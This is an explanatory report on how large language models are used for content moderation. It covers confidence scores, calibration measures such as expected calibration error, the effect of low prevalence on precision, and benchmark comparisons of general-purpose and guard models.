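# Bias and calibration in content moderation by large language models: confidence, accuracy and ideological influence

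## What a moderation model decides and how it errs

Content moderation means deciding which posts, comments and messages an online service allows under its rules. Platforms have used machine-learning software for some of this work since about 2016. Large language models (LLMs), the text-predicting systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are now taking over much of the work of older software and hired reviewers. They also screen the prompts people send to chatbots and the chatbots' replies. A moderation model is any language model used to decide whether content breaks a stated policy.

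A moderation model gives a post a label, for example "violates" or "permitted", and usually a confidence score. Platforms can act on both. The label may be wrong, the score may overstate how often such labels are right, and political information unrelated to the post can shift either one.

In March, Meta (2026) announced that over the next few years it would deploy more advanced AI for enforcement across its apps, which include Facebook and Instagram, and rely less on the outside vendors that supply many of its reviewers. The announcement does not specify the kind of AI, but Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) describes tools built on large language models. According to a Financial Times report relayed in heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), language models have already replaced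 half of the company's human review requests, and Meta wants them to handle 90% for some kinds of content by the end of 2026. People still make the decisions that Meta considers riskiest, such as those on appeals against disabled accounts. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* cites an insider from the same report who complained that the models still take down harmless posts and that there is too little oversight for the pace of the rollout. Meta replies that the models do better in its own tests. The Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) announces new research on the practice.

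### From policy to action

If a platform's policy forbids attacks on people for their national origin but allows quotation for criticism, it permits a comment that quotes an insult against immigrants to condemn the person who wrote the insult.

The platform's software builds a prompt from the text of the policy, the comment, and an instruction to answer with one word, "violates" or "permitted". The language model then computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Suppose it gives "violates" 82% and "permitted" 18%. The label is then "violates", and the model's confidence, the probability it assigns to that label, is 82%. An operator can also ask the model to state its confidence in its answer, but the stated number may differ from the computed one.

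The platform has not yet acted on the comment. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes a two-step process that predates the current models. One AI model predicts whether a post is, say, hate speech, and a separate enforcement system then determines whether to delete the post, demote it or send it to a human review team. A simple enforcement system could use confidence thresholds. Suppose, with cut-offs invented for this example, that the platform automatically removes posts the model labels violating with at least 95% confidence and sends those between 60% and 95% to people. A reviewer will then see our comment and can let it stand. If the model had given the same wrong label 97% confidence, the platform would have removed the comment without anyone looking at it. The size of the confidence score therefore determines which mistakes a person has the chance to catch.

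Meta's *How technology detects violations* explains that most removals happen automatically, without human review, because users post billions of items a day and the company has only thousands of reviewers. Reviewers handle cases where the sentiment is unclear, the language is complex or the image depends on context. Meta orders their queue by how much harm a post could do, how fast it is spreading and how likely it is to violate the rules. The reviewers' decisions then become training data for the next version of the software, so a consistent mistake by reviewers can end up in the model.

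The first step, the written policy, does not fully determine the label. *Bending the Rules* (Keydar, Mor and colleagues, 2026) uses a distinction from legal theory between rules and standards. A rule, such as a speed limit of 50 miles an hour, fixes the outcome in advance, while a standard, such as a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed, leaves the judgment to whoever applies it. The paper argues that Facebook's hate speech policy became steadily more rule-like up to 2025, but that language models enforce it as a standard, through a vast number of tiny context-dependent distinctions that nobody wrote down. This is a legal argument based on one company's policy, and it does not establish how often the labels are wrong. It does give a good reason to measure the labels directly, since users and auditors cannot tell from the policy what the model will do with a borderline post.

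### Toxicity scorers, prompted models and guard models

Before language models could take a policy as input, platforms relied on classifiers trained on a fixed definition of bad content. The best known is the Perspective API, a free service that Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched in 2017. It takes a short text and returns a score between 0 and 1 for "toxicity", which Jigsaw defines as rudeness or disrespect likely to make people leave a discussion. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day, and the *New York Times* used it for its comments.

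Perspective closes on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes the closure to progress in AI and falling demand for a standalone tool, and offers no direct help with migration. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) surveys 241 papers that use or study the service and lists its flaws. Perspective scores a text without knowing who wrote it, to whom, or in reply to what, and it tends to mark comments like the one in our example as hateful. The score does not measure how severe the text is or how many people would object to it. Researchers still used cut-offs such as 0.7 to turn the score into a yes-or-no label, and they often did not report which cut-off they used. Jigsaw also retrained the model without version numbers. When other researchers rescored one standard collection of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts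 moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way. Nobody will be able to rerun the old measurements after the shutdown, so Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective scores for 5.9 million text snippets as a fixed record.

A general-purpose model prompted with a policy, as in the example above, avoids the built-in definition. The operator can change a rule and see the effect on the labels the same day. Previously, operators had to retrain classifiers or contractors first, which Dave Willner, who formerly led trust and safety at OpenAI, compares to "designing airplanes without a wind tunnel". However, large models cost more to run, and they retain what they learned about offensive language before being given the policy.

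Guard models are moderation models that developers fine-tune to label prompts or replies as safe or unsafe. Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma are examples. Both take the policy as part of the prompt. Hartmann and colleagues consider this an improvement, but they point out that it lets whoever writes the prompt define harm, and that people track prompt versions no better than they tracked model versions.

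Some newer models only partly fit this category. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two models with freely downloadable weights that interpret a developer's own policy when they classify content, and the *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) adds that they write out their reasoning in full. CoPE, a smaller model from a company that Willner co-founded, was trained on examples that label the same content differently under different policies, which encourages the model to attend to the policy text.

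Newer moderation models that take the policy as input are not always more accurate than older classifiers. On an internal OpenAI test involving several policies, the larger safeguard model scored 46.3%, against 43.2% for GPT-5, a much bigger general-purpose model of the time. But Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that OpenAI conceded that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples still did better on complex tasks. Those results date from October 2025, and models have improved a good deal since. It is still reasonable to expect that a platform with a stable rule and plenty of labelled examples will gain less from such a model than a platform whose rules change every month.

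### False alarms, misses and the effect of rarity

A moderation model can miss content it should flag, or raise a false alarm by flagging content it should leave alone. Meta illustrates both errors with a false headline about public health. If someone takes a screenshot of the headline, the computer's menu bar may now show along the top, but the claim is still false and letting it through would be a miss. It would be a false alarm to flag a version in which two changed words make the headline true.

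Suppose a model reviews 100,000 posts, of which 1,000 are hateful. The prevalence of hateful posts is then 1%. The model misses 10% of the hateful posts (its miss rate) and flags 5% of the permitted ones (its false-alarm rate).

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Permitted | 4,950 | 94,050 | 99,000 |
| Total | 5,850 | 94,150 | 100,000 |

Recall, the share of hateful posts that the model flags, is 90%. Precision, the share of flagged posts that are hateful, is 900 out of 5,850, or about 15%. If the platform deleted everything the model flagged, it would take down more than five permitted posts for every hateful one.

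Precision is low, even though neither error rate looks high, because hateful posts are rare. The 5% of harmless posts wrongly flagged therefore outnumber the 90% of hateful posts correctly flagged. On a test set in which half the posts are hateful, the same model's precision rises to about 95%. Developers often use such test sets because hateful posts are hard to collect otherwise. Perspective's scores have a related defect, since Jigsaw normalised them against a dataset that was half toxic. Even if a score of 0.7 meant a 70% chance of toxicity in that dataset, it would mean a chance of only about 2% on a site where one post in a hundred is toxic.

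Real prevalence is often lower than 1%. Meta estimates in its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) that adult nudity and sexual activity made up 0.07 to 0.08% of what people saw on Facebook in the second quarter of 2026. At a prevalence of 0.1%, the model in the table would have a precision under 2%. Meta reports a precision of around 91% for Facebook, but that figure describes the actions it takes after applying thresholds and review, not one model's raw flags.

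Raising the threshold is the usual remedy, but it makes the model miss more hateful posts. Suppose a higher threshold cuts the false-alarm rate in the example from 5% to 0.5% and raises the miss rate from 10% to 40%. The model now flags 600 hateful posts and 495 permitted ones, so precision rises from 15% to about 55%, but 300 more hateful posts stay up. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, described this trade-off in January 2025 when he said that the company's filters would need much higher confidence before they took content down, and that Meta would therefore catch less bad material but remove fewer innocent posts. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) confirms that it raised the thresholds. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reports that action against hateful content on Facebook then fell to 3.4 million items, the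 lowest figure since 2018. One cannot attribute the whole fall to the thresholds, because Meta also stopped searching proactively for less severe violations at about the same time.

### Four properties that come apart

Accuracy is the share of all labels that are right. In the example it is 94,950 out of 100,000, or about 95%. A program that flagged nothing would reach 99%, so accuracy is little help in judging a moderation model without the miss and false-alarm rates.

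A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the labels it gives with 80% confidence are right. If the model in the table gave every label with 95% confidence, it would be very nearly calibrated across all 100,000 posts, but far too confident about the flagged posts, which are the ones the platform acts on. Only 15% of those labels are right.

A model that gives every label the same confidence score also fails at error ranking, which means giving wrong labels lower confidence than right ones. A different model might produce the same labels but attach 99.9% confidence to each right one and 99% to each wrong one. Its ranking would be perfect, so reviewers who checked the 5,050 least confident labels would find every mistake. But its calibration would be poor, because every label with 99% confidence would be wrong.

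Political even-handedness depends on how errors are divided between political groups and whether politics changes a label when the content does not warrant it. Suppose that half of the 99,000 permitted posts come from the left and half from the right. The 4,950 false alarms might split evenly, or 4,000 could fall on one side and 950 on the other, for false-alarm rates of about 8% and 2%. Accuracy, precision and recall would be the same in both cases. A model can also be even-handed but too inaccurate to be useful, for example if it wrongly flags half of each side's permitted posts.

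Some unevenness may come from safety alignment, the training that teaches most general-purpose models to refuse or avoid harmful output. That training mainly concerns what the model itself writes, whereas a moderation model judges other people's writing under rules that may permit ugly language. Training a model to avoid slurs could plausibly affect how it labels posts that contain them. Kristina Gligoric of Johns Hopkins University and her team found, as Bernard reported in *Researchers Explore the Use of LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025), that language models typically failed to tell counterspeech from the speech it opposes in at least 15 to 20% of cases. Prompting the models to reason step by step reduced the error substantially, so they are capable of making the distinction. The finding does not show that safety alignment caused the errors. Willner, who has a commercial interest in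 CoPE, says it is less subject to preconceptions about content than the leading general models.

Other unevenness can come from the prompt. A prompt may give the model a persona, which is a description of a person to act as while labelling content, such as a retired conservative from Texas or a progressive student. Researchers use personas to imitate the range of human reviewers. A prompt may also name a source for the post that has a political leaning. Both are forms of ideological framing, which is political information that is not part of the content being judged. The effect of framing can be measured by the flip rate, the share of labels that change when the model labels the same posts twice and only the framing differs. If 3,000 of the 100,000 labels change, the flip rate is 3%, but the number of flagged posts can still be 5,850 both times if as many posts become flagged as stop being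 flagged.

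## How confidence is read from a model and checked against accuracy

The 82% confidence in the example of the quoted insult came from the model's token probabilities. An operator can also ask the model to state its confidence as a number, or put the same question to it several times and count how often the answers agree. Many companies that sell access to language models do not provide token probabilities, which limits the operator's choice of method.

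### Probabilities of the label tokens

Before a language model produces a token, it computes a number, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function converts logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing by the total. A moderation model has only a few allowed answers, so evaluators usually take the total over the label tokens alone. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, calculate the probability of a label *c* in this way:

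$$p(c) = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

Here *z* is a logit, and the sum runs over the allowed labels. If "violates" has a logit of 2.5 and "permitted" has a logit of 1.0, the confidence in "violates" is 12.18 / (12.18 + 2.72), or 82%. With two labels, confidence in the chosen label cannot fall below 50%.

The calculation adds almost no computation, because the model has to compute the logits anyway. But dividing by the total probability of the label tokens can hide a high chance that the model won't give a label. A model might give "violates" 41%, "permitted" 9%, and the remaining 50% to words that begin some other reply, such as a refusal to discuss the post. The formula still yields 82% for "violates", although the model had a 50% chance of giving no label. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that first-token probabilities often did not match the answer the model went on to write, and warned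 of this especially where sensitive questions make refusals likely. Moderation consists largely of such questions, but operators can catch the problem by recording the label tokens' total probability before the division.

Differences in spelling cause smaller errors. "Yes", "yes" and "YES" are different tokens, so *Auditing the Judge* (2026) adds up the probabilities of all the tokens that spell each verdict. This is harder with a commercial service that returns only the 20 most likely tokens. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, instead make the moderation model answer with a single digit: 1 for yes, 0 for no, 2 if the evidence is inconclusive and 3 if the policy does not settle the case. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, uses the letters A and B, but swapping them made two of the four models tested switch between flagging too much and flagging too little on some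 benchmarks.

### What written reasoning does to the probability

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. The probability of the label token is then conditional on that reasoning, so it no longer shows how likely the model was to reach that label. For example, a model run ten times on the same post might conclude "violates" seven times and "permitted" three times, and assign its final label a probability of 99.99% each time. Any single run shows near certainty, but the chance that the model labels the post "violates" is 70%.

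*Cherry-pick Override* (2026) reports an extreme case of this effect in an experiment where an open-weight OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, gave its reasons and then judged whether evidence supported a claim. Across 279 replies, the probability of the verdict token never fell below 0.99998, because the written reasoning had already stated the conclusion and the token only repeated it. In moderation, Bachar and colleagues also found that written reasoning "inflated confidence and harmed calibration", and they left it out of their main results. *Large Language Models in the Task of Automatic Validation* (2025) likewise reports better results from label probabilities without reasoning.

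There is at least one exception, a version of Llama-3.1-8B that its developers had trained to reason. Hu found that its probabilities after reasoning were better calibrated than those of the ordinary version. Its answers were also correct far more often, so its high confidence was better justified.

Developers cannot get token probabilities from some of the strongest models. OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, tells developers to stop requesting them unless they switch reasoning off. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna allow reasoning to be switched off, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not. *LLM-FACETS* (2026) lists OpenAI, DeepSeek and xAI as companies that return token probabilities, but access can be more limited in practice. In *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) got no usable token probabilities from any of the 19 language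 models they reached through an intermediary service in September 2026.

An operator can avoid this by running an open-weight model, but it should measure confidence on the hosting set-up it will use for real posts. *Cherry-pick Override* sent identical prompts to gpt-oss-120b through two hosting services, and the verdicts differed on 62 of 279 claims. Another option is a decision model, a new kind of model that returns a probability for each allowed label and writes no text. The first commercial one, TypeSafe's Jev, appeared in September 2026. Ibrahim and Zaki found it much cheaper than the best language model for each task but less accurate on 14 of 15 tasks.

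### A number the model states

Asking for a confidence rating works with any model that can follow the instruction and adds only a few tokens to the reply. The rating is generated text, though, and models tend to repeat a few values. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models questions on general knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions, and had them rate their confidence from 0 to 100. For every model, the three most frequent values made up between 78% and 92% of the ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a rating of 100 on 68% of the questions and was right on 79% of those.

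Such bunching makes thresholds hard to use. If two-thirds of all labels have a score of 100, a platform cannot automate only the most confident half, because it cannot rank the labels that score 100. Dai and Wang found that, for every model, a scale from 0 to 20 separated right answers from wrong ones better than the usual 0 to 100. Raising the bottom of the scale to 60 did not help, since the answers stayed bunched near the top. The questions were not about moderation, so the shorter scale is worth testing on moderation tasks before anyone relies on it. Bachar and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, add that stated confidence is very sensitive to the wording of the prompt.

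### Agreement among repeated answers

An operator can also run the model several times with some randomness in its choice of tokens and use the share of runs that agree with the majority as the confidence. This needs no access to probabilities, but five runs cost about five times as much as one, which Bachar and colleagues consider too expensive for a large platform.

Five runs with two labels can only produce a confidence of 60%, 80% or 100%. If a model answers with a label straight away and gives "violates" a probability of 82%, all five runs will return "violates" about 37% of the time (0.82 to the fifth power), and the operator will then record a confidence of 100%. For such a model, repeated runs take extra compute and give only a rough estimate of a number that the token probabilities give directly. Repetition makes more sense for a model that reasons before it answers. In the earlier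 example, where seven runs in ten ended in "violates", repeated runs would estimate that 70%, which a single run can't show.

Repetition cannot expose a mistake that the model makes every time. If the model always mistakes a quoted insult for an attack, five runs will give the same wrong answer. The other two signals share this weakness to some degree, since none of the three contains information about the right answer beyond what the model has learned.

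Hu compared all three signals on the same moderation items. For each of six general-purpose models, token probabilities were best at giving wrong labels lower confidence than right ones, but the stated scores, on a scale of 1 to 10, were closer to the models' actual accuracy. In *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement*, however, Wang, Deng and Yang (2026) found that an average of the token probabilities was better calibrated than stated confidence when four open models scored texts for qualities such as politeness. Because these findings differ, choosing a signal from published results alone would be unsafe.

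### Perfect calibration and expected calibration error

To check any of these signals, an evaluator needs posts with known correct labels. (Where people disagree about the correct label, the meaning of calibration itself becomes less clear.) A model is perfectly calibrated if its accuracy equals its confidence at every confidence level *p*:

$$P(\hat{y} = y \mid \hat{p} = p) = p$$

where *ŷ* is the model's label, *y* the correct one and *p̂* the confidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average distance from this ideal:

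$$\mathrm{ECE} = \mathbb{E}\,\big|\,P(\hat{y} = y \mid \hat{p}) - \hat{p}\,\big|$$

Nobody can compute this exactly from a finite test, because very few labels share precisely the same confidence. Evaluators therefore sort the labels into bins of similar confidence, compare average confidence with accuracy in each bin, and weight each gap by the share of labels in the bin:

$$\mathrm{ECE} \approx \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\big|\,\mathrm{acc}_m - \mathrm{conf}_m\,\big|$$

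*M* is the number of bins, *N* the total number of labels and *n* the number of labels in a given bin. For example, a model might give 800 labels with 95% confidence and get 80% of them right, and give another 200 with 65% confidence and get 60% of them right.

| Confidence | Labels | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 800 | 640 | 80% | 0.15 | 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.12 |
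| 65% | 200 | 120 | 60% | 0.05 | 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01 |
| Total | 1,000 | 760 | 76% | | 0.13 |

The ECE is 0.13, which papers often write as 13%. The model's average confidence is 89% and its accuracy is 76%, so the difference between them is also 0.13. The two figures match because the model is overconfident in both bins. If the 200 less confident labels had been right 75% of the time, the difference would have fallen to 0.10, because underconfidence in that bin would have partly offset overconfidence in the other. The ECE would have risen to 0.14, because it counts both as errors.

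A reliability diagram plots the same information, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical. If a model is perfectly calibrated, every bin's point falls on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal show overconfidence. Both points in the example are below it, the one at 95% much further than the one at 65%. The diagram does not show how many labels each bin holds, so Liu and colleagues print a chart of the confidence distribution above each diagram.

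### Bins and small samples

The choice of bins can change the ECE. Suppose a model gives half its labels 91% confidence and gets 99% of them right, and gives the other half 99% confidence and gets 91% right. A single bin from 90% to 100% has an average confidence of 95% and an accuracy of 95%, so the ECE is zero. Narrower bins that separate the two halves give an ECE of 0.08. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) warns that opposite errors can be hidden in this way.

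The choice of bins matters for language models because their confidence tends to cluster near the top of the scale. Evaluators often use ten or fifteen bins of equal width, so most of the labels can land in one or two bins, with the rest nearly empty. One alternative is to draw the boundaries so that each bin holds the same number of labels. Hu computed the ECE both ways, and the models came out in the same order. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) keeps adding bins for as long as accuracy rises from each bin to the next. *V-ECE* (2026) uses no bins and instead trains a classifier to estimate how accurate the model is at each level of confidence.

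More bins also mean fewer labels in each, and small samples push the ECE upwards. If a perfectly calibrated model gives 25 labels in a bin, all at 80% confidence, 20 should be correct, but by chance the number will often be 18 or 22. Either counts as a positive gap because the formula ignores the sign. The expected gap is about 0.06, even though the true error is zero. With 2,500 labels, it shrinks to about 0.006.

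*The Confidence Trap* (2026) shows this effect on real output. It drew 100 random subsets of several sizes from a set of 771 sentences that test for gender bias. The same model's average ECE was 0.263 with 50 sentences and 0.240 with 500, and the results for the small subsets varied five times as much. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) proves that the bias in a closely related measure, which squares the gaps, becomes negligible only if the number of bins grows more slowly than the sample. It cites a proposal to increase the number of bins with the cube root of the sample size, so eight times as many labels would justify only twice as many bins.

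In moderation, even a large sample may contain few of the posts that matter most. The model in the introductory example flagged 5,850 of 100,000 posts. A random sample of 1,000 posts would include about 58 flagged ones, and dividing those among ten bins would leave some bins nearly empty.

### Scores for individual labels

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared distance between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome *o* is 1 for a right label and 0 for a wrong one:

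$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (\hat{p}_i - o_i)^2$$

A right label at 95% confidence adds 0.0025 to the sum and a wrong one adds 0.9025. The model with the ECE of 0.13 has a Brier score of about 0.195. If it had reported calibrated confidences of 80% and 60% for the same labels, the score would have been 0.176. Miscalibration therefore accounts for only a small part of its Brier score, and the rest arises because the model often fails to distinguish the right label from the wrong one.

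Log loss, or negative log-likelihood, is the average of minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label:

$$\mathrm{Log\ loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i(y_i)$$

Log loss penalizes confident mistakes much more severely. With two options, a wrong label scores 3.0 at 95% confidence, 9.2 at 99.99% and infinity at 100%. Evaluators who work with stated confidence therefore have to cap it just below 100%. The example model's log loss is 0.65, and a program that always gave both labels 50% would score 0.69. By this measure the model is hardly better than a coin toss, although it labels 76% of posts correctly. With calibrated confidences it would score 0.53.

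For a platform that acts automatically on high scores, the most practical figure may be the share of labels above 90% confidence that are wrong. In the example, it is 160 out of 800, or 20%, when the stated confidence implies 5%. Those 160 labels are also two-thirds of all the model's errors, and no reviewer would see them if the platform sent only less confident labels for review. Ibrahim and Zaki show why this share needs to be checked for each task. Jev's labels above 90% confidence were right 82% of the time on the median task, but only 38% of the time, barely above chance, when it classified empathy in peer-support conversations.

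### Why a low ECE proves little

If 5% of posts on a site break the rules, a program that labels every post "safe" with 95% confidence is right on 95% of posts. Its confidence matches its accuracy, so its ECE is zero even though it misses every violating post. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns more generally that a predictor that is always very confident can have a deceptively low ECE where accuracy is high anyway.

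Class-conditional ECE, which evaluators compute separately for violating and permitted posts, shows where the program fails. Its confidence is always 95%, but it is right on every permitted post and wrong on every violating one, so the gaps are 0.05 and 0.95 respectively. The measure is better suited to finding where the errors lie than to testing calibration, because even a perfectly calibrated model, such as this program, will usually have gaps in both classes.

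The ECE of zero also depends on the mix of posts. On a test set in which half the posts break the rules, the same program is right 50% of the time and its ECE rises to 0.45. An ECE from a balanced benchmark is therefore weak evidence of calibration on a site where violations are rare, and vice versa.

Changing what goes into a bin can affect the ECE as much. If the model in the introductory example gives every label 95% confidence, its ECE is close to zero. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* defines the ECE on the probability of the positive label, which in moderation would be the probability that a post violates the policy. Flagged posts then have a probability of 95% and unflagged ones 5%, so they fall into separate bins. Since 15% of the flagged posts and 0.1% of the unflagged ones are violations, the ECE is 0.09. The always-safe program would still have an ECE of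 zero under this definition, because it gives every post a 5% chance of violating the policy and 5% of posts do.

Wang and colleagues found a milder form of the same problem, which they call resolution collapse, when they applied standard corrections to models' confidence scores. Some corrections moved all the scores closer to the model's average accuracy. In one case the ECE fell by 87%, from 0.219 to 0.028, while the Brier score fell by only 26%. The corrected scores matched the model's accuracy on average but did little to show which individual labels to trust.

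The Brier score can help here if the evaluator compares it with the score of a constant guess. The always-safe program scores 0.0475, much better than the 0.195 in the earlier example, but only because violations are rare. A second model on the same site flags 60 of 1,000 posts with 60% confidence and is right on 36 of them. It labels the other 940 "safe" with 98.5% confidence and is right on 926. Its ECE is also practically zero, but it catches 36 of the 50 violations, and its Brier score is 0.028.

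The miss rate needs to be checked separately from ECE and log loss. Of the five models that Hu ranked, the one with the lowest ECE and log loss missed the largest share of harmful posts.

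## How overconfident moderation models are

Most language models tested on moderation are overconfident, some by a few percentage points and others by more than 35. The gap between confidence and accuracy depends on the model, the content and whether the confidence comes from token probabilities or from a number in the model's answer.

### General-purpose models on a common test

In September 2026 Hu published Safety-Flag, a benchmark that tests six general-purpose models and four guard models on the same moderation items. It has about 1,400 items, roughly 200 from each of seven older test sets. Some are prompts to a chatbot, some are prompts with the chatbot's reply, and others describe everyday conduct or make statements about social groups. About half the items in each set are harmful, so a model that flagged everything would be right only about half the time.

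The seven test sets define harm differently. Hu kept each set's definition and converted the original labels to "flag" or "do not flag". As a check on the conversion, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 relabelled 150 items without seeing the converted labels. Their labels closely matched the converted ones, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.89 for GPT-5.5 and 0.87 for Claude Opus 4.8 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

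The six general-purpose models are small, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and mostly date from 2024. For each label, Hu recorded both the token probability and the model's own confidence rating.

| Model | Accuracy | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | ECE, token probabilities | ECE, stated confidence | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 86.4% | 18.6% | 8.7% | 0.126 | 0.088 | 1.53 |
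| Gemma-2-9B | 82.7% | 27.2% | 7.5% | 0.168 | 0.105 | 1.51 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.5% | 15.1% | 26.1% | 0.195 | 0.086 | 2.44 |
| Mistral-7B | 74.5% | 40.3% | 10.2% | 0.197 | 0.166 | 1.26 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 67.8% | 9.8% | 54.1% | 0.127 | 0.040 | 0.73 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.6% | 84.8% | 7.7% | 0.368 | 0.189 | 1.42 |

With token probabilities, the expected calibration error (ECE) ranges from 0.126 to 0.368. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its accuracy and ECE add up to its average confidence. For each of the three most accurate models, this sum is about 99%. These models were close to certain about almost every label, so their ECE is close to their error rate. GPT-4.1 mini, a commercial model which Hu ran for reference, fits this pattern, with an accuracy of 84.7% and an ECE of 0.146.

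The models look worse on log loss than on ECE. All six did worse than 0.69, the log loss from giving each label a 50% probability every time. Even Qwen2.5-32B, which labelled 86% of the items correctly, had more than twice that log loss, because it was almost completely confident in many of its wrong labels.

### A low ECE with many misses

Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless items, including a sentence about how hard and freeing it was to come out to one's parents. OLMo-2-7B missed 54% of the harmful ones, including a statement that public schools should exclude disabled children. Neither would make a usable moderator, yet OLMo's expected calibration error (ECE) is nearly the same as that of Qwen2.5-32B, the most accurate model in the table.

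Llama's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.030 on harmful items and 0.730 on harmless ones. It flagged nearly everything, with an average confidence of around 90%. That confidence happened to match its accuracy on harmful items, 92% of which it flagged, but it was just as confident when it wrongly flagged harmless ones.

OLMo's ECE was 0.063 on harmless items and 0.310 on harmful ones. Together with its error rates, these figures imply that it classified 90% of the harmless items correctly with an average confidence of 84%, and 46% of the harmful items correctly with an average confidence of 77%. It was therefore slightly underconfident on the harmless half of the test and heavily overconfident on the harmful half. When the two halves are pooled, the underconfidence partly offsets the overconfidence, and the ECE is about 0.13.

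Violations make up a far smaller share of content on real platforms than in this test. If each model treated harmful and harmless items as it did here, but only 1% of the items were harmful, Llama's ECE would rise to about 0.72 and OLMo's would fall to about 0.06. OLMo would then look well calibrated while still missing more than half of the violations.

A model's calibration also varies with the type of content. OLMo's ECE was 0.039 on Aegis, a set of user prompts and interactions, but 0.446 on BeaverTails, a set of prompts with replies. It also missed 94% of the harmful items in BeaverTails. An operator who tested OLMo only on Aegis would not have found either problem.

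### Guard models

Liu and colleagues carried out the first broad audit of guard models in October 2024, covering nine guards and twelve datasets. WildGuard had the lowest average ECE for labelling prompts, at 14.4%, and MD-Judge had the lowest for labelling replies, at 11.4%. The highest averages were about 28% for both tasks. Liu and colleagues also plotted the confidence of four guards on one set of prompts, and three of them gave most of their labels with 90% to 100% confidence. Calibration was generally worse on adversarial inputs, which people write to get past a model's safeguards.

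The averages combine widely varying results. WildGuard's ECE was 4.4% on one set of prompts and 33.8% on another, so its average is a poor guide to how well calibrated it would be on a new platform.

Guards did somewhat better in Safety-Flag. The four that Hu tested raised false alarms on 4% to 19% of harmless items, against an average of 33% for the general-purpose models. Their ECEs ranged from 0.076 to 0.178, against an average of 0.205. Two of the guards had training data that overlaps with the benchmark, but the guards' average ECE was still 0.13 when Hu excluded those results. For some guards, the improvement came with lower recall. ShieldGemma, whose policy covers only four types of harm, missed half of the harmful items, and Llama Guard 3 missed about a third.

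A larger comparison, by Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, covers 13 guards, including one of their own. Most guards read a text and then predict "safe" or "unsafe" as the next token. Their LLaDA-Guard works the other way round. It hides some of the words and estimates how well it can restore them, first on the assumption that the text is safe and then on the assumption that it is unsafe. The label that makes the words easier to restore wins. The difference between the two log-likelihoods is the score *s*, which converts directly to a probability:

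$$s = \ln p(x \mid \text{unsafe}) - \ln p(x \mid \text{safe}), \qquad P(\text{unsafe} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}}$$

A score of 1.5 gives an 82% probability that a text is unsafe, assuming that safe and unsafe texts are equally common. If only 1% of texts were unsafe, the same score would give a probability of about 4%, so an operator would need to adjust the formula before relying on it for a real platform.

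The table shows five of the 13 guards. F1 combines precision and recall into one score at a cut-off of 50%. The ranking score (the area under the precision-recall curve) measures how well a guard ranks unsafe texts above safe ones across all cut-offs. Both scores have a maximum of 100.

| Guard | F1 | Ranking score | ECE | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 84.9 | 92.7 | 8.8% | 0.33 |
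| WildGuard 7B | 84.8 | 92.7 | 10.9% | 0.48 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 82.8 | 94.1 | 13.8% | 0.48 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 78.1 | 87.3 | 9.5% | 0.47 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 75.8 | 84.1 | 12.7% | 1.69 |

Qwen3Guard was the best of the 13 guards at ranking, but its confidence was less reliable than that of Llama Guard 3, a clearly weaker classifier. Llama Guard 4 had an unremarkable ECE but by far the highest log loss, which suggests that it gave a number of wrong labels with almost total confidence. Lek and colleagues also tested the guards on harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a mosquito. WildGuard and Qwen3Guard had ECEs of about 24% on these prompts, compared with 2% to 3% on their best dataset.

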